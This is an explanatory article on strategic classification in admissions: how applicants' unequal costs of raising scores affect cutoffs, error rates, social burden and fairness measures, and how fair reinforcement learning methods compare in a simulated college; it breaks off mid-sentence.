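The college again adds the test score to half of an essay rating. A faces the same prices as before, so spending 1 adds 20 to the sum through the test or 25 through the essay. Suppose B pays 0.10 for a test point and 0.08 for an essay point, perhaps because good essay help is hard to find without contacts. Spending 1 then adds 10 through the test or 6.25 through the essay. A buys essay help, B buys test preparation, and their reaches are 25 and 10. If applicants are qualified when their true sum is at least 90, the perfect cutoffs are 115 for A and 100 for B. At a single cutoff of 105, the college wrongly admits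 A applicants with true sums from 80 to 90 and wrongly rejects B applicants with true sums from 90 to 95.

Dropping the essay would narrow the difference in reach from 15 points to 10, but the college would lose any information the essay provides about applicants.

Hu and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for any number of features as long as costs are linear, meaning that each extra point on a given feature adds a fixed amount to the cost. No undominated rule wrongly rejects anyone in A or wrongly admits anyone in B. For A, the proof starts with a rule that rejects some qualified A applicants and changes it to also admit anyone who meets the perfect rule for A, which those applicants can do. No unqualified A applicant can meet the added rule, and no unqualified B applicant can either, because B applicants can't raise their features as far. The new rule makes fewer errors than the old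 one, so the old one was dominated.

The paper states that an analogous argument works for B but doesn't write it out. That argument would presumably require applicants to meet two rules at once, and with several features an applicant may be able to meet either rule but not both. That half of the theorem is therefore easier to trust for a single score than for many.

### Why the college can't use two cutoffs

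A college could remove every error in the running example by requiring a score of 80 from group A and 70 from group B. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the college must publish one rule for everyone, because very few institutions can openly apply different rules to different groups, especially legally protected ones.

Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, quantifies the error this restriction causes. The paper studies a public programme that helps some people and harms others, with a cutoff on predicted benefit that applicants can spend resources to reach, but the same arithmetic applies here. With one cutoff, the effective threshold for at least one group must be wrong by at least half the difference between the longest and shortest reach. In the running example, that minimum is 5 points, at a cutoff of 75.

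In a simulation with three groups, Bong finds that ignoring manipulation loses 0.135 units of benefit per person compared with the ideal allocation. The best common cutoff loses 0.012, and separate cutoffs lose 0.001. The best common cutoff therefore avoids most of the loss from gaming, but the remaining loss is uneven across groups. A common cutoff high enough to exclude everyone the programme would harm has to account for the group that can raise its scores the most. This cutoff raises the loss in the worst-affected group to 0.073, compared with 0.027 at the cutoff that best protects that group.

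In the United States, race is the clearest example of a trait for which colleges can't set separate cutoffs. In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court based its analysis on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Education Next, 2023). The ruling also covers private colleges that take federal money, because the Court treats a violation of that guarantee as a violation of Title VI, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal money.

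The government is pursuing such cases. Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026) tracks the colleges that the Justice Department has accused. The most recent was George Washington University, at the end of August. Earlier that month, the department accused Duke University's law school, according to ABC News' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026).

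Race would be a poor guide to manipulation costs in any case, because Black and white students in the 2012 survey had prepared for or taken admissions tests at about the same rate. Income or school poverty would be closer to the model's group B, but the 2023 ruling did not settle whether schools may set cutoffs by either measure.

*Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a dispute over separate cutoffs in which race plays no explicit part. Four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, choose pupils by lottery among those who do well enough on standardised tests, and pupils from more affluent schools need higher scores to enter the lottery. A parents' group argues that the district designed this policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian American pupils, many of whom attend the affluent schools. Lower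 courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented at the selective schools compared with the applicant pool.

The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to consider whether the parents must show disproportionate harm of that kind to prove intentional discrimination. It had declined to hear two similar cases since 2023, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. Chung (2026), in *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*, expects a ruling by the end of June.

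A label such as school poverty doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose raising a score by one point costs half of all applicants 0.05 and the other half 0.10. Of the lower-cost half, 80 percent attend affluent schools, and of the higher-cost half, 80 percent attend poor ones. The college sets a cutoff of 80 for applicants from affluent schools and 70 for those from poor schools. Errors then occur only among the 20 percent of applicants whose school type doesn't match their costs. A tenth of those applicants fall in the range where the wrong cutoff changes the decision, so the errors affect 2 percent of all applicants, compared with 5 percent under the best single cutoff. Some families might respond by moving to a school with the lower cutoff, which would be another form of manipulation.

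Colleges could also keep the cutoff and change what admission is worth. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows how an institution can even out its errors by attaching different rewards or penalties to the same decision for different groups. Its model is about people who choose whether to comply with a rule, so it doesn't carry over directly. In the running example, though, a scholarship that made admission worth 2 to B applicants would give them a reach of 20 points, and a cutoff of 80 would then make no errors in either group. But a B applicant with a true score of 60 would spend 2 to get in, twice what an A applicant with the same score spends. Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing B's costs instead leaves both groups worse off.

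### When the college doesn't know the costs

The college in the model knows exactly what it costs each group to raise a score. Suppose instead that it faces a single group and knows only that the group's reach is between 10 and 20 points. The arithmetic is the same as for two groups with reaches of 10 and 20. A cutoff of 75 limits the error in the effective threshold to 5 points in either direction, and no other cutoff does better in the worst case.

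If a college slightly misjudges how far applicants can raise their scores, the number of applicants affected depends on how their true scores are distributed. Suppose half have true scores of 59.5 and half have 60.5, and the college believes each can gain at most 20 points. It sets a cutoff of 80, expecting to admit only the higher-scoring half. If applicants can actually gain 21 points, everyone gets in and half of the decisions are wrong.

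Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that this danger exists for a broad class of costs. However close the assumed costs are to the real ones, there is some population for which a rule that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the real ones. Real applicants' scores are rarely clustered in this way, and when scores are evenly spread, a one-point misjudgement misclassifies 1 percent of the group. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case error across all plausible costs.

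A college might also estimate the costs from how applicants behave. Bong points out that when an applicant starts below a known cutoff and meets it, her group's reach must be at least the distance she covered, and when an applicant falls short, her group's reach must be less than the distance she needed to cover. With enough applicants, the two bounds come close together. The method assumes that everyone in a group has the same reach and that luck plays no part. Otherwise, some applicants succeed from further below the cutoff than others who fail, and no single value for the group's reach fits the data.

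In another of Bong's simulations, using a more cautious estimate of reach, the upper bound instead of the midpoint, cut the harm from wrong acceptances by nine tenths but almost doubled the benefit lost through wrong rejections. A college that used the upper bound would turn away more qualified applicants, and under a common cutoff most of them would be in group B.

The costs may also change in response to the rule. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that knows this year's costs but has only a range for next year's, which shifts with this year's weights. In the paper's simulations, some of which use admissions data, a college that accounts for this shift makes slightly worse decisions in the first year but faces less gaming in the second. The college faces one population at a time, so the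 model doesn't show whether the difference between A and B would grow or shrink.

### When the groups overlap

Under the cost condition, everyone in a group has the same cost of raising a score. But some poor students have a free tutor or a parent who teaches, and some well-off students have no time to prepare. Suppose the cost is 0.05 per point for 80 percent of A applicants and 0.10 for the other 20 percent, and that these shares are reversed in B. At a cutoff of 75, the college wrongly admits 4 percent of A and 1 percent of B, and it wrongly rejects 1 percent of A and 4 percent of B. Each group now has both kinds of error, and the difference in admission rates falls from 10 percentage points to 6.

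A weaker version of the result holds if, at every true score and for any number of points, the share of applicants who can afford to raise their score by that much is at least as large in A as in B. Then at any cutoff, an A applicant is at least as likely to get in as a B applicant with the same true score. Individual B applicants with access to cheap coaching can still do better than most A applicants.

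## What qualified applicants pay to get in

Suppose the cutoff is 75, and two qualified applicants, one from group A and one from group B, both have true scores of 66. Both raise their scores by nine points and get in, so the college makes no error about either of them. Admission is worth 1 to each, but the nine points cost the A applicant 0.45 and the B applicant 0.90, leaving net gains of 0.55 and 0.10. Hu and colleagues study wrong admissions and wrong rejections, which don't capture this difference.

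### Social burden and social gap

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proposed a measure that includes it. For an applicant with features x, find the cheapest profile x′ that the rule f accepts:

b(x) = min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1

This is zero if the college would accept her as she is. The *social burden* of the rule on group m is the average of b(x) over the qualified members of that group:

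S_m(f) = E[b(x) | qualified, group m]

The *social gap* is the difference between the groups, S_B(f) − S_A(f).

In the running example, qualified applicants have true scores spread evenly from 60 to 100. At a cutoff of 75, 37.5 percent of them start below the cutoff and need to gain 7.5 points on average. The burden on A is 0.375 × 7.5 × 0.05, or about 0.14, and the burden on B is twice that, about 0.28. At a cutoff of 80, half of them start below the cutoff and need to gain 10 points on average, so the burden is 0.25 on A and 0.50 on B.

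| Cutoff | Errors (share of all applicants) | Social burden, A | Social burden, B | Average spent by qualified A | Average spent by qualified B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 5% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 85 | 10% | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A college that counts only errors has no reason to prefer 70 or 80, but the burden on both groups is four times as high at 80, which is a reason to choose 70.

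The last two columns show why social burden includes what qualified applicants would have to pay to get in, even when they don't pay it. Milli and colleagues call this a hypothetical cost. At a cutoff of 80, a B applicant with a true score between 60 and 70 would have to pay between 1 and 2, so she pays nothing and the college rejects her. Qualified B applicants therefore spend half as much on average as qualified A applicants, and counting only actual spending would make B seem to have it easier.

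Milli and colleagues also consider *social utility*, the average payoff to qualified applicants: 1 minus the cost for those who get in, and 0 for those who give up. In the example, A's advantage on this measure is 0.06 at a cutoff of 70, 0.11 at 75, and 0.125 at both 80 and 85. The social gap keeps growing above 80, but only because it includes costs that no applicant incurs. Milli and colleagues prefer social burden because it doesn't assume that applicants respond optimally. They acknowledge that the gap in social utility need not grow with the cutoff.

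The comparison between groups also depends on the unit. In dollars, at the earlier price of $50 per point for both groups, the social burden at 75 is the same for each, about $141. Dividing by the most a family would pay makes sense if poverty sets that limit. It would be misleading if B families cared less about this college, because caring less would also raise their price in the model.

Costs also vary within a group, which averages don't show. At a cutoff of 75, a qualified group A applicant bears a cost of 0.70 if her true score is 61 and none if it is 76. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) describes fairness in the cost to each individual as an open problem and argues that any fixed cutoff treats similar people near it too differently.

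### Why accuracy raises the burden

In Milli and colleagues' model, an applicant's features indicate only how likely she is to be qualified. This probability, called her *outcome likelihood*, is always above zero. The college wants to make as many correct decisions as possible after applicants have responded.

The main assumption is that costs are *outcome monotonic*. Moving to a profile with a higher likelihood of success costs something, and any other move is free. The cost is greater for applicants who start at a lower likelihood or aim for a higher one. This assumption is natural for a single test score but strong for several features, because it lets an applicant exchange good essays and a poor test score for poor essays and a good test score at no cost, provided both profiles have the same likelihood of success.

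The proof that accuracy raises the burden then takes five steps:

1. Every rule works like a cutoff on likelihood, for the same reason that every rule reduces to a single cutoff under separable costs. Only the cheapest accepted profile matters, and here that is the one with the lowest likelihood.
2. If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate cutoff would be a likelihood of one half.
3. When applicants do respond, a cutoff below one half is never more accurate than one half. It lets in everyone whom the cutoff of one half lets in, and anyone it adds is more likely than not to be unqualified. The college can therefore only gain accuracy by going above one half.
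4. A higher cutoff makes admission cheaper for nobody, so the burden can't fall.
5. If accuracy has changed, the higher cutoff must exclude some people who got in before. Some of them are qualified, because every likelihood is above zero, and getting in now costs them more. The burden has therefore risen.

The running example is an extreme case in which the likelihood jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at a score of 60. If each added point costs every applicant 0.05, the error-free cutoff of 80 has the highest burden of any cutoff worth considering. Milli and colleagues argue that most institutions should choose a cutoff between the uncorrected one (60 here) and the fully corrected one (80).

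They give another argument for lower cutoffs in the game where the college can't commit to its rule. A cutoff is then stable only if the college has no reason to change it after seeing the scores. At a cutoff of 70, the applicants who have raised their scores to exactly 70 have true scores between 50 and 70. Half of them are qualified, so the college gains nothing by rejecting them all. At a cutoff below 70, most of the applicants who raise their scores to meet it are unqualified, so the college would want to raise the cutoff. Every cutoff from 70 to 80 is stable, and the burden at 70 is a quarter of the burden at 80.

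The burden is also lower if applicants are less calculating than the model assumes. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) finds that the best cutoff and its social burden fall as more applicants ignore the rule, or as applicants respond to it less precisely. In the example, with a price of 0.05 for everyone, the best cutoff stays at 80 if fewer than half of applicants ignore the rule. If more than half do, it drops to 60 and the burden disappears.

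The theorem is compatible with an accurate model imposing a lighter burden than an inaccurate one. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that the burden tends to be highest at intermediate accuracy and is consistently lower for the most accurate models. Models with similar accuracy can also impose very different burdens. A college whose model predicts poorly may therefore be able to both improve accuracy and reduce the burden by finding a better model instead of moving the cutoff.

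### Lower scores and higher prices

A social gap can arise even if both groups pay the same price. Let F_m(x) be the share of qualified members of group m whose true score is below x. With a price of α per point, the burden at cutoff σ is

S_m(σ) = α ∫₀^σ F_m(x) dx

because each extra point on the cutoff costs α for every qualified applicant below it. Milli and colleagues call B *disadvantaged in features* if F_B is above F_A at every level. Raising the cutoff then affects more qualified people in B than in A, so the gap is positive and grows with the cutoff. The proof extends to other costs as long as a better starting position saves an applicant at least as much when the cutoff is high as when it is low.

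This can happen when the measured features understate what B's members can do. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may indicate carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone learning English. If B applicants again qualify at 55, and the cost per point is 0.05 for everyone, the burden on B is 0.22 at a cutoff of 75 and 0.35 at 80, compared with 0.14 and 0.25 for A.

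The other source of a gap is price. Suppose the qualified members of both groups have the same distribution of features, but every change costs B κ times as much as A, with κ greater than 1. Each B applicant's cheapest route then costs κ times what it would cost an A applicant with the same features, so

S_B(σ) − S_A(σ) = κS_A(σ) − S_A(σ) = (κ − 1) S_A(σ)

A's burden never falls as the cutoff rises, so the gap never shrinks. In the running example, κ is 2, so the gap equals A's burden, which is 0.14 at a cutoff of 75 and 0.25 at a cutoff of 80. If κ were 3, the gap would be twice as large.

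The constant multiple shortens the proof, but the result doesn't require it. Hu and colleagues' condition that no stretch of the scale costs less for B is enough. When the cutoff rises from 75 to 80, an applicant who starts below 75 bears the added cost of going from 75 to 80, and one who starts at 77 bears the cost of going from 77 to 80. In both cases, the extra cost is at least as high for B.

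Milli and colleagues expect lower scores and higher costs per point to compound when a group has both. In the example, at a cutoff of 75, lower scores alone produce a gap of 0.08 and higher costs alone produce a gap of 0.14. Together they produce a gap of 0.30, because B needs more points and each point costs more.

They worry about a large gap because some qualified B applicants will not try at all, and those who do get in start out worse off, for instance with loans to repay. They also cite evidence that many high-achieving students from poor families never apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would usually make these colleges cheaper for them. They attribute this to a lack of information, which they treat as a higher cost.

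### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues' only empirical test was on lending. They used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100, and counted a borrower as qualified if she did not fall 90 or more days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. A typical cutoff for the best interest rates is 58 on this scale. Borrowers can raise their scores artificially, for example by opening a certain number of credit lines.

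Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and the two distributions were ordered as the theorem on features requires. Milli and colleagues then assumed that every point costs the same amount α and calculated the social gap for cutoffs from 0 to 100. For every α they tried, the gap widened as the cutoff rose, and it widened faster when α was larger. It widened faster still when they also assumed that points cost Black borrowers κ times as much.

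The data support the claim about starting scores. The results about the gap follow from that claim and the assumed costs, because with a fixed cost per point, the formula above makes the gap grow with the cutoff and in proportion to α. The study did not observe what any borrower spent to raise a score. Applying it to admissions would require each group's test scores for students who went on to do well at college, and some evidence of what those students spent to raise their scores.

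### Other measures of unequal effort

Other researchers measure unequal effort without asking who is qualified. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, survey several such measures, including these three:

- *Equal recourse*, from Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, requires the average distance to acceptance to be the same among the rejected members of each group.
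- *Bounded-effort fairness*, from Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, sets a limit on effort and compares how much each group could gain within it. For a yes-or-no decision, that is the share of the whole group who could turn a rejection into an admission.
- *Equal improvability*, from Guldogan and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, uses the same kind of limit but takes the share among rejected people only.

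The table shows the result of each formula for the running example. The calculations treat everyone with a true score below the cutoff as initially rejected, use each group's own cost of raising a score, and set the effort limit at 1. Each cell gives A's value, then B's.

| Measure | Cutoff 60 | Cutoff 75 | Cutoff 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social burden | 0 / 0 | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.50 |
| Equal recourse (average cost) | 1.50 / 3.00 | 1.88 / 3.75 | 2.00 / 4.00 |
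| Bounded effort | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% |
| Equal improvability | 33.3% / 16.7% | 26.7% / 13.3% | 25.0% / 12.5% |

At a cutoff of 60, no qualified applicant has to raise their score to get in, so the social gap is zero. B is still worse off on the other three measures because they count unqualified applicants. As the cutoff rises to 80, the social gap grows, the bounded-effort gap stays at 10 percentage points, and the improvability gap narrows from 16.7 points to 12.5. A college that judged its rule by equal improvability would therefore conclude that a higher cutoff was fairer.

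Equal recourse moves in the same direction as social burden here, but at a cutoff of 75, four fifths of the applicants it averages over are unqualified. Guldogan and colleagues object that a few people very far from the cutoff can dominate the average. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, add that equal recourse ignores how many people are rejected. If a college rejects 100 people from one group and 1,000 from another of the same size, and each rejected person faces the same cost, the college still satisfies equal recourse.

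Bounded effort and equal improvability can also contradict each other. Suppose a college rejects 50 percent of A and 80 percent of B, and a fifth of the rejected people in each group could get in within the effort limit. Improvability is equal, but the bounded-effort shares are 10 percent for A and 16 percent for B, so B seems to have the advantage. Guldogan and colleagues prove that a rule can satisfy both measures only if it admits the two groups at equal rates. The results also depend on the limit. If it were 7.5 instead of 1, everyone in the running example could reach a cutoff of 75, and both gaps would be zero because the groups have equal rejection rates. Using data on students' grades, Heidari and colleagues found that a related measure, the average effort needed for a given reward, made the same model look unfair to men, unfair to women or fair, depending on the reward they chose.

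As originally applied, none of the three measures would detect the difference in cost between A and B. Gupta and colleagues and Guldogan and colleagues measure distance the same way for everybody. Heidari and colleagues measure effort by rank within a person's own group, so a score that few people in the group have reached counts as hard to reach. That detects a group with lower scores, but A and B have identical scores in the running example, so 15 points is the same step in rank for both. Their formula allows weights that differ by group, but they set every weight to 1. Guldogan and colleagues also exclude changes that don't make a person better qualified, so their measure would leave out coaching that raises scores without teaching anything.

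Barrainkua and colleagues point out that the gap in social burden can close because the advantaged group's burden has risen, so they recommend also looking at the burden on the worst-off group. In tests on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, they trained a model to give more weight to qualified people who faced high costs. In one comparison by race, this reduced the worst-off group's burden from 4.56 to 3.01, measured as distance between profiles, although the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.85. A standard correction that equalises recall raised the worst-off group's burden in eight of nine comparisons. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, also show that standard fairness constraints don't guarantee a smaller difference in manipulation costs.

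In the running example, a tax that doubled A's price to 0.10 would raise A's burden to 0.28 at a cutoff of 75. This would close the gap between the groups but leave B no better off. With the tax in place, however, neither group could buy more than 10 points, so the college could lower its cutoff to 70 and make no errors. The burden would then fall to 0.13 in both groups, slightly less than A's burden at 75 before the tax.

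## Why finite budgets make admissions a sequential problem

In the running example, every applicant can pay up to 1, which is what admission is worth to her. Some families in group B cannot afford that, and how much this matters depends on whether their money has to last beyond a single decision.

Suppose an applicant has b to spend on one application and a point costs her p. The most points she will add is then

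reach = min(1, b) ÷ p

A B applicant with b = 0.5 can add 5 points instead of 10. The college finds the effective threshold by using this smaller increase in the same formulas as before. The limit of 1 applies anew to each decision. If the budget b is also renewed each time, the college's choices this year don't affect what anyone can spend next year, so it can solve each year's problem separately.

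A budget that has to cover several decisions changes this, because whatever an applicant spends on the first is gone when she comes to the second:

b(next) = b(now) − amount spent now

How much of her budget an applicant spends on raising her score depends on the college's cutoff. The rule the college uses in one round therefore changes how much applicants have left to spend in later rounds, so a rule that does well in one round can do badly over several.

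### An example with three rounds

Suppose the same people apply in turn for a summer programme, a scholarship and a degree course. Each has its own test with a cutoff of 75, and each is worth $1,000 to every applicant. Coaching for one test doesn't help with the next, and applicants who win one place can still apply for another. Raising a score by one point costs $50 in group A and $100 in group B, perhaps because B families live far from any tutor. Everyone starts with $1,500, or 1.5 times what one admission is worth.

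Two qualified applicants, one from each group, both have a true score of 65 and need ten more points in every round to get in. The A applicant spends 0.5 each time and gets in all three times. The B applicant spends 1.0 to get in the first time and has 0.5 left, which would only raise her score to 70 in the second round. The college rejects her in the second and third rounds, although she is as qualified as before. If each applicant had a new budget of 1.5 for every round, both would get in every time.

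The table extends this to all applicants, under the assumption that they don't save for later rounds. Each applicant therefore pays whenever the bill is at most 1 and she can afford it.

| Round | Effective threshold, A | Effective threshold, B | Errors in A (share of A) | Errors in B (share of B) | Recall, A | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 65 | 5% wrongly admitted | 5% wrongly rejected | 100% | 87.5% |
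| 2 | 60 | 67.5 | none | 7.5% wrongly rejected | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 65 | 70 | 5% wrongly rejected | 10% wrongly rejected | 87.5% | 75% |

An applicant can pay in all three rounds only if each round costs no more than 0.5, which is enough to raise a score by ten points in A and five in B. The thresholds in the last row are therefore 65 for A and 70 for B.

The college set its cutoff at 75, 15 points above the qualifying score, to offset inflated scores. This makes sense in round 1, when one in six of the applicants who show exactly 75 is unqualified. By round 3, all applicants who show 75 are qualified, because the unqualified applicants who paid to raise their scores earlier have run out of money. With the cutoff still at 75, the college now rejects qualified applicants in both groups, so Hu and colleagues' finding that every error in group A is a wrong admission no longer holds. If no applicant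 had any money left, all would show their true scores, and a cutoff of 75 would reject 37.5 percent of the qualified applicants in each group.

Lowering the cutoff helps less than one might expect, because applicants somewhat below it have spent the most, while those far below it never found it worth paying and still have their full budgets. Suppose the college lowers its cutoff to 70 in round 3. An A applicant with a true score of 52 bought no points in the first two rounds, when the 23 she needed would have cost 1.15. Now she buys 18 points for 0.90 and gets in. An A applicant with a true score of 61 has already paid 0.70 twice and has 0.10 left. She needs 0.45, so the college rejects her.

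This could not happen within a group in the one-shot game, where a higher true score never hurts an applicant. Once applicants have different spending histories, there may be no effective threshold. The lower cutoff still produces fewer errors overall in round 3 (about 5.8 percent of applicants, compared with 7.5 percent), but more than half of those errors are now wrong admissions in A.

### State, action, reward and policy

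Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a *Markov decision process*, which has four main ingredients. Gohar and colleagues illustrate them with a bank that decides on loans, where the applicants' incomes can be the state and the bank's profits the reward. In the admissions example they are as follows:

- The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here it is each applicant's group, true score and remaining budget.
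- An *action* is what the college does, such as setting this round's cutoff or admitting the applicant in front of it.
- The *reward* is a number that the college receives after each action, for instance 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.
- A *policy* is a rule that picks an action on the basis of what the college can see.

Another rule, the *transition*, determines the next state from the current state and the action. In the example, it subtracts what applicants have spent. "Markov" means that the present state contains all the history that matters. If a B applicant has 0.5 left, how she got there makes no difference. A college that can't see budgets observes only part of the state.

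The college looks for the policy π with the highest expected *return*, the sum of its rewards over time:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent as much as an immediate one. *Reinforcement learning* methods find a good policy by trial and error. Gohar and colleagues warn that these methods need a lot of data and often don't suit real applications. A college has only one admissions cycle a year, so researchers train their policies on simulated applicants.

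Fairness over time also needs its own definition. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, points out that equal recall at every step doesn't guarantee equal recall overall. Suppose a college admits 80 percent of qualified applicants from each group in the first year and 40 percent in the second. Group A has 80 qualified applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 80. Over the two years, the college admits 72 of A's 100 qualified applicants and 48 of B's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

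Averaging the yearly gaps would show no unfairness here. Gohar and colleagues describe an alternative, the *long-term benefit rate*. For each group, it is the number of qualified applicants admitted over the whole period divided by the total number of qualified applicants in that period. In this example, the gap between the groups' rates is 24 percentage points.

### Simulations with an unchanging population

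Srinivasan's article introduced ML-fairness-gym, a free toolkit from Google for building simulations. An *agent*, such as a bank or a college, acts, the environment changes in response, and the agent observes part of the result before acting again. Srinivasan prefers this to a fixed set of past records when decisions have lasting effects, because past records often leave out what would have happened to people the institution rejected and can't show how a new rule would change the people who apply next.

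The toolkit's lending example shows how much long-term effects can matter. Borrowers who repay gain credit score and borrowers who default lose it. A bank that had to equalise recall at each step gave the disadvantaged group many more loans than a bank that only maximised profit. But more borrowers in that group also defaulted, so the credit score gap between the groups grew. Srinivasan notes that one could call this policy better or worse for the group, depending on whether one counts loans or credit scores.

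*Fairness is not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same toolkit to simulate a college whose applicants know its rule and can pay to raise their scores, for instance through test preparation. A college that knows the cost functions can learn a rule nearly as accurate as the best rule on unmanipulated scores. This is the same correction as raising the cutoff from 60 to 80 in the running example, except that the college learns it from experience.

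According to ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, this environment reproduces the models of Hu and colleagues and Milli and colleagues, which are one-shot games. Repeating the game gives the college more data, but it doesn't use up anyone's money unless the simulation includes budgets.

### A simulated college with hidden budgets

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, rebuilt the admissions environment with a population that changes over time. Their groups 1 and 2 correspond to A and B. One run of the simulation works like this:

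1. The program creates 1,000 people, half in each group. Each has a true score from 1 to 10 and a budget from 0 to 5. Scores average 8 in A and 5 in B, and budgets average 4 in A and 2 in B, all following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.
2. At each of 1,000 steps, it draws one person from the pool as the applicant.
3. With probability ε = 0.5, she is able to pay to raise her score, provided her budget allows it. What she pays comes out of her budget for good.
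4. The college sees her group and her observed score, but not her budget, and admits or rejects her.
5. Her chance of success, for example of graduating, depends only on her true score. It is 0 at a score of 1 and rises by 0.1 with each point, to 0.9 at a score of 10.
6. The college receives +1 for admitting someone who succeeds and −1 for rejecting someone who would have succeeded. In all other cases it receives 0, so admitting a student who fails costs nothing.
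7. An admitted applicant leaves the pool. A rejected one stays in it and may come up again, with whatever is left of her budget.

In the running example, an applicant spends from her budget to raise her score only if doing so will get her admitted. In the simulation, as the paper describes it, whether she can spend depends partly on chance, and she may spend and still be rejected. Rejected applicants can therefore reapply with smaller budgets. This would never happen if applicants spent only when it guaranteed admission and left once admitted.

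The groups also differ in their true scores. An average A applicant has a 70 percent chance of success and an average B applicant has a 40 percent chance, whereas A and B are equally qualified in the running example. The list of settings omits the cost of raising a score by one point, so it is hard to judge how many points a budget of 2 or 4 would cover.

### Recall and burden under seven methods

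Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the college's policy, three of which ignore fairness. The first, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), is a standard reinforcement learning method. It tries out the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. The second, a *deep Q-network* (DQN), estimates the long-run value of admitting and of rejecting, and picks the action with the higher estimate. The third is a classifier trained on examples to minimise errors, without accounting for the future effects of its decisions.

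Three others are existing methods that add a fairness requirement to PPO. A-PPO is designed to equalise recall, ELBERT-PO the long-term benefit rate, and Lag-PPO the college's expected return from each group. Lag-PPO comes from *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023), which proves that for small problems a learner can find the best fair policy without breaking the fairness requirement at any point during training.

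Bisimulator is the authors' own method. Each figure in the table is a mean with its 95 percent confidence interval, from ten training runs with five test episodes each.

| Method | Return | Burden, A | Burden, B | Recall, A | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 193.92 ± 6.55 | 1.32 ± 0.01 | 1.83 ± 0.42 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| DQN | 197.04 ± 5.14 | 1.31 ± 0.01 | 1.69 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.28 ± 0.04 |
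| Classifier | 194.78 ± 6.13 | 1.32 ± 0.01 | 1.45 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Lag-PPO | 151.94 ± 40.48 | 1.39 ± 0.10 | 1.30 ± 0.15 | 0.85 ± 0.17 | 0.79 ± 0.16 |
| A-PPO | 172.30 ± 35.49 | 1.31 ± 0.01 | 1.25 ± 0.11 | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 0.74 ± 0.27 |
| ELBERT-PO | 201.60 ± 10.91 | 1.31 ± 0.00 | 1.22 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| Bisimulator with PPO | 192.42 ± 7.05 | 1.32 ± 0.01 | 1.18 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

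PPO admits almost every group A applicant who would succeed but rejects nearly four in five of those in group B. The classifier, which doesn't plan ahead, treats group B better than either standard reinforcement learning method does. Bisimulator has perfect recall for both groups, and its return is so close to PPO's that the difference could easily be due to chance. It does about as well when combined with DQN.

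ELBERT-PO also does well. Its recall for B is 8 points lower than Bisimulator's, but its return is slightly higher. Lag-PPO's and A-PPO's results vary much more, and both methods reject some qualified A applicants whom the others admit.

### How Bisimulator changes rewards and costs

Most fair-learning methods tell the learner to maximise its return subject to a constraint. Bisimulator leaves the learner alone and changes what it learns from. Two applicants are *bisimilar* under a policy if they bring the college the same expected reward now and lead to equivalent situations afterwards. The *bisimulation metric* measures how far a pair is from this:

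d = |difference in reward| + γ × (distance between what follows)

The difference in expected return between two applicants cannot exceed d, because a return consists of the present reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If the method brings d close to zero for pairs from different groups, the college expects about the same return from both. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues define fairness as this equality of returns.

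The method reduces the first term by adding a correction to the college's reward:

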